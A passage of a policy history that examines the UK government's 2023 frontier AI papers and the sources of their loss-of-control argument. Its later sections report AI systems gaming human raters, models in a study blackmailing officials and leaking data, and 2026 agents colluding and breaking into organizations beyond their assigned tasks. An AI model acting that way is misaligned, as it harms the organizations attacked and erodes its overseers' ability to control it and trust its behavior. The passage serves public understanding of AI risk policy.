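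Officials concluded only that the risks needed more research, "regardless of likelihood". The one risk they called "overarching" was a loss of trust that would "permanently deny us and future generations" the benefits of AI. The wording resembles the definition of an existential risk in its permanent loss and its concern for future generations, but the loss here is of the technology rather than a catastrophe. The resemblance may be a coincidence, but the passage shows how much of the March white paper's pro-innovation outlook had survived.

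Officials stated that the paper was not a policy position. The Government Office for Science's annex and the guide to company practices carry similar disclaimers. Ministers were less careful afterwards. In the government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation government response*, they boasted of a world first and called the published work "our assessment", so they could claim it as an achievement without having to defend its individual statements.

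### The eight reviewers

Officials thanked eight outside experts for comments on the discussion paper.

- Yoshua Bengio, the Montreal computer scientist on the Taskforce's advisory board, had warned publicly of catastrophic harm from loss of control.
- Paul Christiano, also on that board, represented alignment research and led the Alignment Research Center.
- Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, was a prominent skeptic of extreme-risk claims and of inflated claims for AI in general.
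- Sara Hooker ran a research lab at the AI company Cohere. Her cited work deals with biased algorithms and with the reliability of methods for explaining a model's decisions.
- Irene Solaiman worked at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, and studied the social impact of AI and how openly developers should release it.
- William Isaac studied ethics and social effects at Google DeepMind.
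- Alexander Babuta directed a center for technology and national security at the Alan Turing Institute.
- John McDermid, an engineer at the University of York, led a program on assuring the safety of autonomous systems.

None of the eight panel members worked at FHI, CSER or GovAI, and only Christiano came from the wider network. He and Bengio were the members most closely identified with catastrophic risk. Narayanan, Hooker, Solaiman and Isaac were better known for work on harms that AI was already causing, and the other two came from security and safety engineering. This mix suggests the government did not choose the panel to endorse the existential-risk view.

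The UK government said that the reviewers "only provided comments for consideration" and that the paper did not represent their opinions. It has not published the comments, so Narayanan's listing as a reviewer does not show that he accepted the passages on loss of control. His comments may have led the government to soften them, or he may have objected without effect.

At least seven of the paper's notes cite the reviewers' own publications, including two by Narayanan, two by Hooker and two by Bengio. Reviewers often suggest their own work, but officials may equally have read it first and invited them to review because of it.

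One sentence looks like an attempt to reconcile the two camps. Officials wrote that discrimination by a biased model could count as "a kind of alignment problem", because the system was behaving in ways its developers had not intended, and concluded that both alignment and AI ethics deserved investment. They were applying the term "alignment", which came from people worried about superintelligent machines, to recruitment and lending decisions.

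### The Government Office for Science and its experts

The Government Office for Science, which supports the government's chief scientific adviser, wrote the annex on future risks. Its staff consulted more than 50 experts and searched the literature between April and September 2023. This work began before the Downing Street meeting of 24 May, the extinction statement and the announcement of the summit. Some officials were therefore interested in the long-term dangers of AI before Sunak publicly changed his tone, though the study did not commit the government to holding a summit.

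The UK government named 50 people and four national academies and institutes in the acknowledgements. Three of the people had posts at the centers: Shahar Avin and Haydn Belfield at CSER, and the economist Anton Korinek, who led GovAI's work on the economics of AI while holding a chair at the University of Virginia. Nobody was listed under FHI. Charlotte Stix came from Apollo Research, a safety group that also worked with the Taskforce.

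Companies were much better represented. Fifteen of the 50 held company posts, and seven of those worked for Google DeepMind, including its chief executive, Demis Hassabis. Geoffrey Hinton was on the list, along with many British academics who worked on robotics, medicine, law or language technology. The list also included scholars of the social side of technology, such as Jack Stilgoe of University College London and Shannon Vallor, who held a chair in the ethics of AI at Edinburgh.

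The office warned that many experts who expected artificial general intelligence soon had a commercial stake in it, since a reputation for powerful models attracts investment. Among the people the office consulted, estimates of when it would arrive ranged from 2025 to 2070 to never. Several of those at the leading laboratories thought some form of it was possible within five to ten years. The office concluded that arguing about the label might not be productive, because a model could be dangerous without matching humans at everything.

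The centers' influence on the paper is hard to identify because so many people contributed to it. Avin and Belfield had written about AI risk for years, and Avin had co-written the May and July papers on frontier models, so they could supply arguments that few others on the list could. The office did not attribute any passage to a named adviser, and it said the paper did not necessarily reflect the contributors' views.

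### Five versions of 2030

The Government Office for Science also wrote five scenarios for 2030, based on five uncertainties: how capable AI becomes, who owns and can use it, how well safety measures work, how widely people use it, and how well countries cooperate. More than 30 experts from industry and academia contributed, and the office combined their workshop ideas with a systematic method for finding which outcomes could plausibly occur together.

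| Scenario | How AI develops | What goes wrong by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable advanced AI | Open-source developers combine existing tools into autonomous agents in the late 2020s | Accidents, worse cyberattacks, and terrorists trying to make biological weapons |
| AI disrupts the workforce | Large firms sell narrow systems that do particular jobs well | Unemployment, poverty and a public backlash, though users think the systems technically safe |
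| AI "Wild West" | Many firms and states run moderately capable systems | Scams, voice cloning and espionage on a scale the authorities cannot handle |
| Advanced AI on a knife edge | A large company claims to have built artificial general intelligence | Testers cannot tell whether the system hides its behavior, and some fear that it could improve itself out of control |
| AI disappoints | Accuracy problems and a shortage of good data slow progress | Investors leave, few people benefit, and some misuse continues |

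Existential risk appears in one of the five scenarios, the knife edge, where the office listed preventing it among the main policy questions. The other four concern ordinary crime, jobs, autonomous tools in the wrong hands, and commercial failure. Someone who saw extinction as the central issue would probably have given more space to how it could happen, and would not have ended with a scenario in which the technology disappoints.

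The scenarios are gloomy partly because of how the office designed them. It left out new government action so that officials could test their policies against each future, and it avoided any scenario that was largely pleasant. It said that scenarios were not predictions and gave none of them a probability, so the table doesn't show that the government expected a crisis.

### The intelligence view of generative AI

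The second annex, *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*, is much shorter and covers about 18 months. It draws on research, expert opinion, open sources and intelligence assessments, and leaves out military uses. It has no reference list, so it is the only one of the four papers that readers cannot check against its evidence.

They listed six main risks:

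- cyberattacks
- new weak points in digital systems
- loss of trust in information
- political manipulation
- insecure use of AI in important services
- instructions for weapons

*Safety and Security Risks of Generative Artificial Intelligence to 2025* judged that generative AI was more likely to amplify existing risks than to create wholly new ones. Criminals would probably use it for fraud and blackmail, while terrorists would still struggle to obtain the physical materials for a sophisticated attack.

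The annex's wording is more precise than academic writing on AI risk usually is. It ends with the fixed scale that British intelligence analysts use, in which each phrase stands for a range of probabilities. The annex rates AI "unlikely" to automate hacking fully by 2025, which means a 25–35% chance that it would. It rates open models "highly unlikely", or 10–20%, to overtake the leading commercial ones by then.

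The six risks do not include loss of control or human extinction. The annex supports the misuse half of the summit's agenda but gives no sign that the intelligence agencies were the source of the other half, loss of control. The omission is only limited evidence about the agencies' role, because the annex's short time horizon would have excluded dangers from future systems anyway.

### A guide for companies

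The government wrote the fourth paper, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), for a handful of companies. It describes nine practices that frontier AI developers might adopt. At the government's request, six companies published their own policies to go with it. The UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* lists them as Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta.

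Six of the nine practices matched commitments that leading companies had already made in July, such as outside testing, protection of model weights and labels for AI-generated material. Officials added monitoring for misuse and checks on training data. They put an unfamiliar idea first, "responsible capability scaling", which works in steps:

1. A developer assesses the risks of a model before training it, using results from earlier models and expert forecasts.
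2. It defines in advance the level of risk it will not accept, with observations specific enough that different people would agree when a model had reached it.
3. It commits to particular safeguards for each level.
4. If a model reaches a level before those safeguards are ready, the developer pauses training or release.
5. It tells the government, and lets outsiders verify what it has done.

This is close to the testing scheme that Shevlane and colleagues, including people from GovAI, CSER and CLTR, proposed in May. Anthropic had already adopted a scaling policy in September, so the idea had reached the industry before the government's papers came out. Officials said they had worked with research institutes, companies and civil society throughout, but named none of them when describing that work.

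The guide imposed no requirements, and officials called it a "potential menu". In practice, it turned a research proposal into a standard that outsiders could compare the companies' policies against.

### Sorting the 279 notes

The table sorts the discussion paper's 279 notes by origin. Each note counts once, under the first work it names. The table lists that work under the place where its first-named author worked at the time, or under the body that published it. Posts on the alignment community's web forums count as the wider network. University research goes into three rows by subject, and work from research institutes outside universities goes into the closest of those rows. Notes that only define a term or add a remark have their own row.

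| Origin | Notes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Academic machine learning and other science | 66 | Methods for defeating a chatbot's safeguards; protein design |
| AI companies | 61 | OpenAI's GPT-4 report; Google's PaLM model |
| News, business and security firms | 40 | Reports of ransomware attacks; Goldman Sachs on jobs |
| Economics, law, policy and other social research | 38 | David Autor on work; the Nuclear Threat Initiative on biology |
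| Definitions and remarks without a source | 21 | What "compute" means |
| The wider network | 18 | Epoch on computing power; Cotra and Karnofsky on progress in AI |
| Government and other public bodies | 17 | The competition regulator on foundation models; Ofcom on misinformation |
| AI ethics | 13 | Abeba Birhane on bias; Kapoor and Narayanan on AI and social media |
| The centers | 5 | Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman; Dafoe; Seger and colleagues |

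These figures are approximate because many papers have authors in both a university and a company, and another reader would classify some of them differently. The ethics row understates how much of the cited work was about ethics, because companies employed many of the field's researchers. The company row, for example, includes several DeepMind papers on the social harms of language models. No intelligence agency appears by name, and the link to secret material is a note that cites the second annex.

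The gap between the centers and everyone else is too wide for such counting choices to matter. The centers account for about 2% of the 258 notes that cite something. A much looser rule, counting any work anywhere in a note if one of its authors had ever belonged to a center, would raise the total to around 15 or 20, still under a tenth. It would include Korinek's economics papers, an FHI report by Eric Drexler that comes second in its note, and the May paper on model evaluation, whose first author was at DeepMind.

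Four of the five notes are outside the passage on loss of control, whose sources need to be discussed separately. These four cover more varied subjects than one would expect from the centers' reputation.

- **Development races.** Officials wrote that even a willing company may be unable to commit to strict safety standards if its rivals do not. They cited Allan Dafoe's overview of AI governance and a 2016 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, *Racing to the precipice*. It models teams that can finish sooner by taking fewer precautions. More teams and more hostility between them can raise the danger, and so can better information about one another's progress. Officials used the general point and left out the finding about information.
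- **Informed decision-making.** Elizabeth Seger and colleagues at CSER wrote a 2020 report on threats to democratic societies' ability to make informed decisions. The government cited it on the way that competition for attention works against accuracy. The passage is about misinformation, and extinction does not come into it.
- **Forecasts.** A survey of machine-learning researchers, led by Katja Grace when she was at FHI, is one of three that officials used on the arrival of human-level AI. They reported that the median respondent in some surveys gave it more than a 10% chance by 2035, and added that critics had objected to the surveys. Fewer than one in five people had responded to the most recent one.
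- **Access to models.** Toby Shevlane's proposal for "structured access", which came out of GovAI's circle, appears where officials explain that a company can let people use a model without handing it over.

### What the notes reveal about influence

The wider network's 18 notes were more important than their number suggests, because 13 of them support the account of what AI could do and how fast it was improving. Officials wrote that the computing power used to train leading models had grown by a factor of 55 million in a decade, and that training data was growing by more than 50% a year. Both figures came from researchers at Epoch, a group that tracks trends in AI. Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy supplied the evidence that progress had surprised forecasters, and Holden Karnofsky, the organisation's co-founder, supplied the argument that trends in computing costs pointed to a real chance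 of human-level AI by 2035.

Clifford also told MPs that Sunak had decided to act because of the pace of AI development. The network had therefore helped to document the fact that the prime minister's adviser found most persuasive, but it was not the only source. Officials relied just as heavily on OpenAI and DeepMind for the "scaling laws", which predict how a model improves as developers add computing power and data, and Hogarth had been following the same growth as an investor.

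A count like this shows what research the officials knew and were willing to be publicly associated with. It also shows that the government did not simply copy its case from the centers, since more than nine-tenths of the citations are to other sources.

The discussion paper's notes are weak evidence that the research they cite influenced the government. Sunak had announced the summit in June, and officials had set out its scope in September, weeks before the paper appeared. The notes may record what persuaded the government, or they may be support that officials gathered for a choice they had already made, and they would look the same in either case.

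Counting citations also treats all notes as equal. Officials cited ChemCrow, a system that lets a language model use chemistry software, in three notes and Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in one, but this doesn't mean ChemCrow did three times as much to shape British policy. Some notes cite opponents. For example, officials cited Emily Bender and Alex Hanna for the view that talk of human extinction distracts from real harm.

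Ideas can also reach government without being cited, for example through a conversation with an adviser or a year's secondment. The government did not credit any researcher for the summit's pairing of misuse with loss of control, although Shevlane and colleagues had used a very similar pair in May.

Some notes do suggest personal contact. Ten cite work marked "forthcoming", which an official could hardly have found in a library search. They cover five works: an analysis by Epoch, a paper by Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy and two colleagues, an economics paper by Korinek, a study of how to protect AI models from theft, and a report on biology from the Nuclear Threat Initiative. Epoch and Davidson belong to the wider network and Korinek had his GovAI post, so people near the centers were probably sharing drafts with the government. The other two works came from different American institutes,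 which suggests that officials were asking widely.

### How firmly each paper stated extreme risk

The October papers are more cautious about catastrophe than their reputation suggests, and they do not agree with one another.

The discussion paper is the most careful. The word "existential" appears only in the titles of works in its notes. Officials called catastrophic loss of control a "hypothetical and hotly disputed risk" and reported that many experts thought it very unlikely, while many others thought it was a real possibility and could be permanent. They wrote that "many, if not most" researchers did not expect AI to match human performance generally within twenty years. They were firmer about misuse, writing that frontier AI would "almost certainly" continue to lower the barriers for less skilled attackers.

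The Government Office for Science addressed existential risk most directly and gave it a separate heading. It wrote that there was "insufficient evidence to rule out" an existential threat from future systems that people misused, failed to align or could not control. It also said that many experts saw few plausible routes to such an outcome, and that focusing on unpredictable future risks "at the expense of clear near-term risks" would be inefficient.

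The summary of the same annex uses "highly unlikely" to report those experts' view. On the probability scale printed at the end, that phrase means 10–20%, which would be an alarming estimate for the end of civilization. The office almost certainly meant the phrase in its ordinary sense, since the full text uses "very low likelihood" instead. The slip shows that the language of intelligence assessment is poorly suited to a danger that nobody can measure.

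The office also defined existential risk as human extinction or societal collapse, dropping Bostrom's condition that the loss be permanent. Under this definition, a war that wrecked modern states for a century would qualify.

None of the papers repeats the March white paper's judgment, "high impact but low probability". The government stopped giving an estimate of its own, reported the disagreement among experts, and treated the uncertainty as a reason to do research. In the guide for companies, officials also asked developers to assess "low-probability risks of severe harm" before training a model, whereas in March ministers had treated low probability as a reason to watch and wait.

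## The argument that humans could lose control of AI, and its sources

Loss of control takes up the last part of the discussion paper and 32 of its 279 notes. Only one of those notes, to chapter 7 of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, refers to work from the centers. But officials relied on that chapter for the claim that a machine with almost any goal would have a reason to gain power, and much of the argument depends on that claim.

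### Two routes to losing control

The UK government described two ways humans could lose control of AI. People may hand important decisions to AI systems because the systems are cheaper or better at making them, until it becomes too hard to take those decisions back. AI systems may also act to gain influence and reduce human control. The two can combine, since a system that already runs a large part of the economy has less control left to gain.

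According to officials, an AI system could actively reduce human control only if it were disposed to do so and capable enough to succeed when people tried to stop it. The argument has five steps.

1. A system has a harmful goal, either because a bad actor gave it one or because training produced a goal that nobody intended.
2. More influence and less human interference would help it achieve that goal.
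3. It consistently acts to advance its goals, so it tries to reduce human control.
4. It is capable enough to overcome countermeasures.
5. It has, or can get, control of something that matters, such as military or financial systems.

A skeptic can reject the conclusion by rejecting any one of these steps. The handover of control to AI is harder to dismiss because it doesn't depend on most of them. No machine has to have a plan, and people only have to keep making choices that each look sensible. Officials compared it to climate change, which many people can see happening and still find difficult to stop.

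Officials mentioned terrorists as bad actors in the first step, along with people who regard advanced AI as humanity's natural successor, citing a talk by Richard Sutton, a leading machine-learning researcher. They added in a note that if some safeguards make AI less capable, people who remove them could have stronger systems than responsible users do.

### The slow handover

Officials began their argument with existing automation. Recommendation algorithms had increased people's consumption of extremist material, and medical algorithms had misdiagnosed American patients, yet organizations kept giving such systems more to do. In a Deloitte survey, 43% of people who used generative AI wrongly believed its answers were always factually correct, and 38% believed it was unbiased.

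This is decent evidence that people trust AI too much, but weaker evidence that the systems are "misaligned", as officials described them, because a program that gives a wrong diagnosis may just be poor at diagnosis.

To argue that overreliance on AI could lead to a lasting loss of control, officials cited two posts from the alignment community's web forums by title, without naming the writers. One was *What failure looks like* (2019) by Paul Christiano, who was also one of the eight reviewers of the officials' paper. In the post, Christiano rejected the usual picture of a malicious machine that takes everyone by surprise.

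Christiano started from the difference between goals that are easy to measure and goals that people care about. A police force can reduce reported crime by preventing crime or by discouraging people from reporting it. Machine learning finds strategies by trying huge numbers of them and keeping whatever scores best, so it will get better at the measurable goal faster than at the real one. For a time people will notice the difference and correct the measures. Eventually the systems become too complicated for unaided human reasoning, and people need similar systems to make the corrections. Countries that slow down fall behind economically and militarily. Christiano thought there might never be a moment when everyone agreed that something had gone wrong, partly because people really would be getting richer for a while.

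In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he explained why society could not simply reverse course. He compared the situation to having delegated the world's work to 100 billion employees. By then nobody else could do the work, and the employees could stop anyone who tried to dismiss them.

The other post, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (Critch, 2021), was by Andrew Critch, a former research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American alignment group. It imagined companies adopting software to manage their staff. Firms that automate less fall behind. The most automated firms start trading mainly with one another, too quickly for banks and regulators to follow, and sell people many cheap goods. By the time everyone realizes that the firms' objectives conflict with human survival, people depend on the firms and cannot shut them down. The companies then gradually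 use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

Critch told the story three ways, changing which jobs went first and how the banks responded, and it ended the same way each time. He described the events as a "robust agent-agnostic process", meaning one that continues whichever people or machines carry out the steps. He compared it to friends walking to a restaurant. If one wanders off, the rest carry on and the straggler catches up.

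Christiano and Critch disagreed about the remedy. Christiano was describing what happens if researchers fail to solve alignment. Critch thought societies would also have to reduce competitive pressure, because even if one system or company were aligned or shut down, competition would push the others in the same direction. The difference matters for British policy, which relied on testing individual models, because a model could pass every test and companies could still be afraid to stop using it.

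Critch's idea has an Oxford connection. He listed similar earlier work, including Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe's concept of "structural risk" and the paper on development races that Bostrom wrote with two colleagues. Shevlane and colleagues had set structural risks aside in their May paper, but officials put them back with the handover.

One reply to the handover story is that it assumes human reasoning stays the same. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, commented under Christiano's post that people could also use better AI to improve their own thinking. Christiano wrote in the same discussion that in his median outcome people would align AI well enough to avoid catastrophe. Officials were therefore citing a description of failure by someone who thought it would probably be avoided.

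### Why almost any goal could favor power

Chapter 7 of *Superintelligence* grew out of a paper that Bostrom published from FHI. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, defended two theses.

Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A very intelligent machine could therefore have no final goal except calculating the digits of pi.

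The instrumental convergence thesis is that some intermediate aims would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals in most situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom discussed five: staying in existence, keeping the same final goals, becoming more intelligent, getting better technology and acquiring resources. For example, a machine whose goal is to calculate digits of pi has a reason to avoid destruction and to acquire more computers, since both would help it find more digits.

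Even a modest goal might not limit such a machine. Bostrom imagined one whose only aim is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, there is still a tiny chance that it has miscounted, and each check makes that chance a little smaller. The benefit shrinks quickly, but if checking has no downside for the machine and no other action would serve its aim better, it never has a reason to stop, and it can always use more resources for checking.

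The underlying idea came from Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). Bostrom acknowledged this but disliked the word "drive". He pointed out that people have no urge to file their tax returns, but most do it because it saves them trouble.

The oldest objection to the orthogonality thesis is that a truly intelligent being would understand that it should not destroy people to calculate pi. Bostrom answered that his definition of intelligence doesn't include moral insight. Even if moral facts exist and fully understanding them would motivate anyone to act on them, a machine might be excellent at planning but lack the ability to understand those facts.

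That is a good answer, but it supports only a claim about what is possible. In *Bostrom on Superintelligence* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2014), the legal scholar John Danaher noted that Bostrom's replies to critics depend heavily on the assumption that someone *could* program a machine with stable and overwhelming final goals. Bostrom conceded in a note that the thesis does not show how easy it would be to give a machine a particular goal. It also does not show which goals companies' machines will have in practice.

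Critics of instrumental convergence can object that its definition takes the usefulness of power as grounds for thinking agents would probably pursue it, when many useful things are not worth what it takes to get or keep them. Bostrom himself noted that an agent with access to good advice may not bother to become cleverer, and that the sea squirt digests part of its own brain once it has settled on a rock. He also accepted that an agent among rivals of similar strength may gain nothing by expanding. His case for unlimited acquisition is strongest for a single superintelligence with no serious opponents, which is very different from a chatbot that competes with several others.

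The gap weakens the claim that AI would take over the world more than the claim that it would resist correction. Even a system with a limited goal can have a reason to avoid a shutdown that would interrupt its task. So a reader who finds Bostrom's paperclip machine absurd can still think officials were right to worry about systems that evade oversight.

Another complaint is that the theory attributes ruthlessness to ordinary software. A blogger at Utrecht University, writing for Responsible Intelligent Systems in *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), took Omohundro to mean that for goal-seeking machines like those that already exist, the goal always justifies the means. But Omohundro defined drives as tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted", which allows for designers to counteract them. Officials cited experiments on whether designers can do that reliably.

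### Unintended goals in experiments

Officials wrote that researchers had seen "many examples" of unintended goal-directed behavior in the laboratory, and cited five works. One, by Lauro Langosco and colleagues, illustrates well what the evidence supports.

The researchers trained an AI agent to play CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right. The agent learned to play well and seemed to be trying to get the coin. But when the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent often ran past it to the right-hand end of the level, still jumping skillfully over the obstacles.

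The reward was correct throughout, since the agent earned it only by reaching the coin. But "get the coin" and "go right" produced the same behavior in every training level, so nothing in training taught the agent to prefer one over the other. The researchers call this goal misgeneralization. The agent kept its abilities in the new situation but used them to pursue the wrong goal, which is more worrying than if it had broken down. Reassuringly, moving the coin in even a small share of the training levels made the problem much less common.

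In other experiments, the reward was at fault. OpenAI and DeepMind researchers trained a simulated robot hand to grasp an object by asking people to judge videos of its attempts. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be holding it. This is a case of specification gaming, in which a system satisfies the measure without achieving its purpose. It is also a small-scale example of Christiano's worry about reported crime.

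The CoinRun paper came partly from Cambridge, but not from CSER. One of its researchers was David Krueger, the machine-learning academic who later helped the Taskforce plan its research.

These experiments support only the first step of the argument. An agent that runs to the wrong end of a video game is not trying to gain influence over anyone. To connect unintended goals with a disposition to reduce human control, officials cited Bostrom and then two works from 2022, one by Richard Ngo and colleagues and the other by Joseph Carlsmith.

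Ngo, who worked at OpenAI, adapted Bostrom's reasoning to the way companies train modern models. He and his colleagues argued that a model trained on human approval could learn to deceive its raters, develop goals that it keeps pursuing outside training, and seek power to achieve them. Christiano had made a related point in the second half of his 2019 post. Training selects whatever performs well, and a system seeking influence would perform well so that people would use it. Tests that reward good behavior would therefore also reward a system that was pretending. Christiano said he did not know how often training would produce such systems.

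Ngo had himself questioned that post in 2019, asking why the systems with the most influence would risk a catastrophe when they had the most to lose and might instead police one another. Wei Dai, another commenter, suggested that the systems might fear losing their influence to a human counterattack. He also pointed to the military commanders who became warlords in early twentieth-century China, apparently without much coordination.

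Carlsmith, a philosopher at Open Philanthropy, broke the argument into six claims about the period up to 2070 and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones were true.

| Claim | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that plans, acts as an agent and understands its strategic position | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and deploy it | 80% |
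| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that people still want to use | 40% |
| Some of the misaligned systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly everyone | 40% |
| This amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95% |

"Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?", by Joseph Carlsmith, multiplies the probabilities of six premises to estimate about a 5% chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070. Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10%. British officials cited his work on why AI systems with goals might seek power, but did not include his estimates.

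The result depends heavily on judgments with little data behind them. Someone who is twice as pessimistic as Carlsmith about alignment, and puts 80% in the third row, doubles the total to about 10%. Someone who instead puts 4% in the fifth row gets 0.5%. People more worried than Carlsmith have complained that any prediction will look unlikely if it is split into enough stages. A defender can answer that the stages at least let people find out where they disagree.

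The philosopher David Thorstad, in a series of essays called *Exaggerating the Risks*, criticized Carlsmith's argument for the same weakness that critics find in Bostrom's. Showing that power would help an AI system achieve its goals does not show that the system would pursue power to the point of disempowering humanity. Carlsmith's argument is partly protected from this objection because he treats damaging power-seeking and total disempowerment as separate claims and gives the second a probability of 40%. But the experiments of 2022 could not justify that figure, which still needs an argument.

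### What AI systems could do in 2023

Officials were more confident about what AI could do than about what it would tend to do, though they wrote that current abilities did not pose significant risks. As evidence on manipulation, they cited a study in which 1,500 people wrote about a topic with help from a language model that favored one side. In a later survey, those people agreed with the model's view considerably more often. They also cited a simple deception game in which larger models lied more persuasively. Hacking was another concern, because a system that could break into computers might get money and computing power without persuading anybody.

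The writing study is evidence that a person could use AI to influence other people, and that this ability would be useful to a system with its own aims. Because researchers chose the model's opinion, the study is not evidence that a system would use the ability without instructions.

ARC Evals had been testing new models for autonomous replication and adaptation, the ability that would most weaken human control. Officials wrote that no existing system had this ability, but that AI agents could perform "some relevant tasks". Their only source was an ARC Evals study of four agents based on models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

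The agents attempted 12 tasks and completed only the easiest. According to the discussion paper's note on the tests, they were inconsistent at listing the ten leading stories on the BBC's news site and failed to identify a company's recent recruits from its web pages. These tasks were much simpler than running an independent copy of oneself, so officials had good grounds for their statement. But the researchers warned that their tests could not rule out that the next generation of models would have this ability.

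### Older sources and the Oxford and Cambridge links

The argument is much older than the centers. A House of Lords Library briefing for a January 2026 debate traces it to the early days of computer science and cites Alan Turing. In a lecture of about 1951, Turing said that thinking machines would soon outstrip human abilities and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. In 1960 Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, added the concern now called alignment. He warned that people who use a machine they cannot interrupt in time had better be sure its purpose is the one they really want.

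In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent" machine that could design better machines than people can, setting off an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that it would be the last invention humanity needed to make, provided it was docile enough to explain how to keep it under control.

All these ideas were in print decades before FHI opened, but Turing and Good had connections with the two universities. Turing had studied and held a fellowship at Cambridge, though he was working in Manchester by 1951. Good took his doctorate at Cambridge and listed Trinity College, Oxford, as one of his addresses on the 1965 paper. Both men had also been codebreakers at Bletchley Park, where the government held its summit. These historical links are not evidence about lobbying in 2023.

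Omohundro, the head of Self-Aware Systems, a small company in Palo Alto, California, presented his paper in March 2008 at a conference at the University of Memphis. Turing, Wiener and Good had warned that machines might escape control, and Omohundro gave a general reason why they would try, even if their designers had given them harmless goals.

At Oxford, Bostrom then separated the idea's claim about goals from its claim about intelligence, listed exceptions that Omohundro's bolder wording leaves out, and published the result in a bestseller. The idea would have existed without FHI, but officials would probably have had to cite a less famous version.

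Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, made a similar argument. He argued that developers should build machines that remain uncertain about what people want and therefore accept correction. Officials cited him for the view that current AI development leads to loss of control by default. He had studied physics at Oxford and advised CSER, so he had ties to the centers, but his arguments do not depend on theirs.

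| Part of the argument | Main source in the notes | Where the work was done | Connection to the centers |
|---|---|---|---|
| People hand over control | Christiano; Critch | Posts on alignment forums | Indirect: Critch drew on Oxford work |
| Training produces unintended goals | Langosco and colleagues; researchers at DeepMind and OpenAI | Cambridge and company laboratories | University only |
| Many goals favor power | Bostrom | FHI | Direct |
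| Systems would act on those goals | Ngo and colleagues; Carlsmith | OpenAI; Open Philanthropy | Shared donor, in Carlsmith's case |
| Systems are gaining the abilities | ARC Evals | Alignment Research Center | Shared donor |
| Loss of control is the default | Russell | Berkeley | Adviser to CSER |

The wider network and the companies supplied more of the argument than the centers did, including nearly all of its recent parts. In 2023, an official would have learned more from ARC Evals than from Bostrom about whether a language model could copy itself, but more from Bostrom about why that might matter.

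### The skeptics that officials cited

For the opposing view, officials relied on one magazine article, cited twice, by the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna. Bender and Hanna wanted people to attend to present harms, including wrongful arrests and wider surveillance. They also objected to the research behind the fears, much of which comes from companies and has not been peer reviewed, and they believed that language models produce plausible text but understand nothing.

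If a language model has no goals, the first step of the argument fails for the systems that officials were writing about, and the other steps need not be considered. Defenders reply that the argument depends on behavior rather than understanding. The CoinRun agent presumably understood nothing about coins, but it still headed consistently for the wrong place.

Bender and Hanna's article was a poor choice as the main source for the doubters because it did not examine each step of the argument. The notes cite none of the philosophical criticism of instrumental convergence. To support the statement that many experts are worried, officials named Hinton and Bengio and quoted the extinction statement. A reader who followed up both sets of notes would learn that eminent people disagreed, but would find it harder to learn why.

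### The evidence since 2023

Later official reviews kept both routes. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio chaired, called them passive and active loss of control, according to the House of Lords Library. It adds that passive loss could occur because AI makes decisions too quickly or in too complicated a way for anyone to supervise, a cause officials had mentioned only briefly. Evidence on the active route has changed more.

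In January 2026 the House of Lords Library still reported agreement among experts that existing AI systems could not undermine human control. It added that the 2025 international report had found "rudimentary versions" of some of the necessary abilities, and that AISI had written in December 2025 that some of them were improving. AISI had tested systems on simplified versions of the tasks needed to copy themselves across the internet, and success rates had risen steeply since 2023, though in controlled conditions. The 2026 international report also judged that existing systems lacked the abilities needed to undermine human control. It noted that models had become better at telling tests from real use, which weakens testing in a way that Shevlane and colleagues had described in 2023.

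By then, researchers had also tested models' dispositions outside video games. The House of Lords Library describes a study in which models with harmless business goals worked in an imaginary company. Under stress, some blackmailed officials, leaked sensitive information and disobeyed commands. The researchers had designed the situations to provoke bad behavior, so the study gives little evidence of how often it would happen in an ordinary office. But it weakens the claim that language models cannot act against instructions in pursuit of a goal.

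The incidents of 2026 went further because they affected real organizations. In July, OpenAI agents being tested on their hacking skills broke into Hugging Face. METR, the independent body that grew out of ARC Evals, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents meant to work in isolation had been exchanging messages and about 700 had joined the attack. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organizations during badly configured tests.

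In September, *The Next Web* reported that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, with some protections switched off. In 29.2% of simulated runs, the model attacked targets outside its assignment without being asked to, compared with 6.3% for an earlier OpenAI model.

These events changed the status of the third and fourth steps. In 2023 officials could cite no case in which an AI system had acted against a real organization without being told to, and that year's agents had trouble with a news site. By the autumn of 2026 there were several such cases, and they involved the hacking ability that officials had listed as a future danger.

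METR thought that the agents in the July attack mainly wanted to understand how the test was scored. That resembles the case of the robot hand more than a machine seeking unlimited resources. Still, the agents did not need a grand ambition to break into a company to do better on a test, which is the sort of intermediate step that Bostrom described.

OpenAI could still stop its agents. It moved to contain them and later paused some training. But it did not work out until 20 July, a week after the attack and four days after Hugging Face had made it public, that they were probably responsible. This was a temporary failure of oversight, whereas the discussion paper was about control that people could not recover. The agents also did not need to survive independently to carry out the break-ins. The break-ins are strong evidence about how well agents can hack and whether they obey, but much weaker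 evidence against the 2023 statement that no system could persist, replicate and adapt on its own.

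## Loss of control in the Bletchley summit's agenda and conclusions

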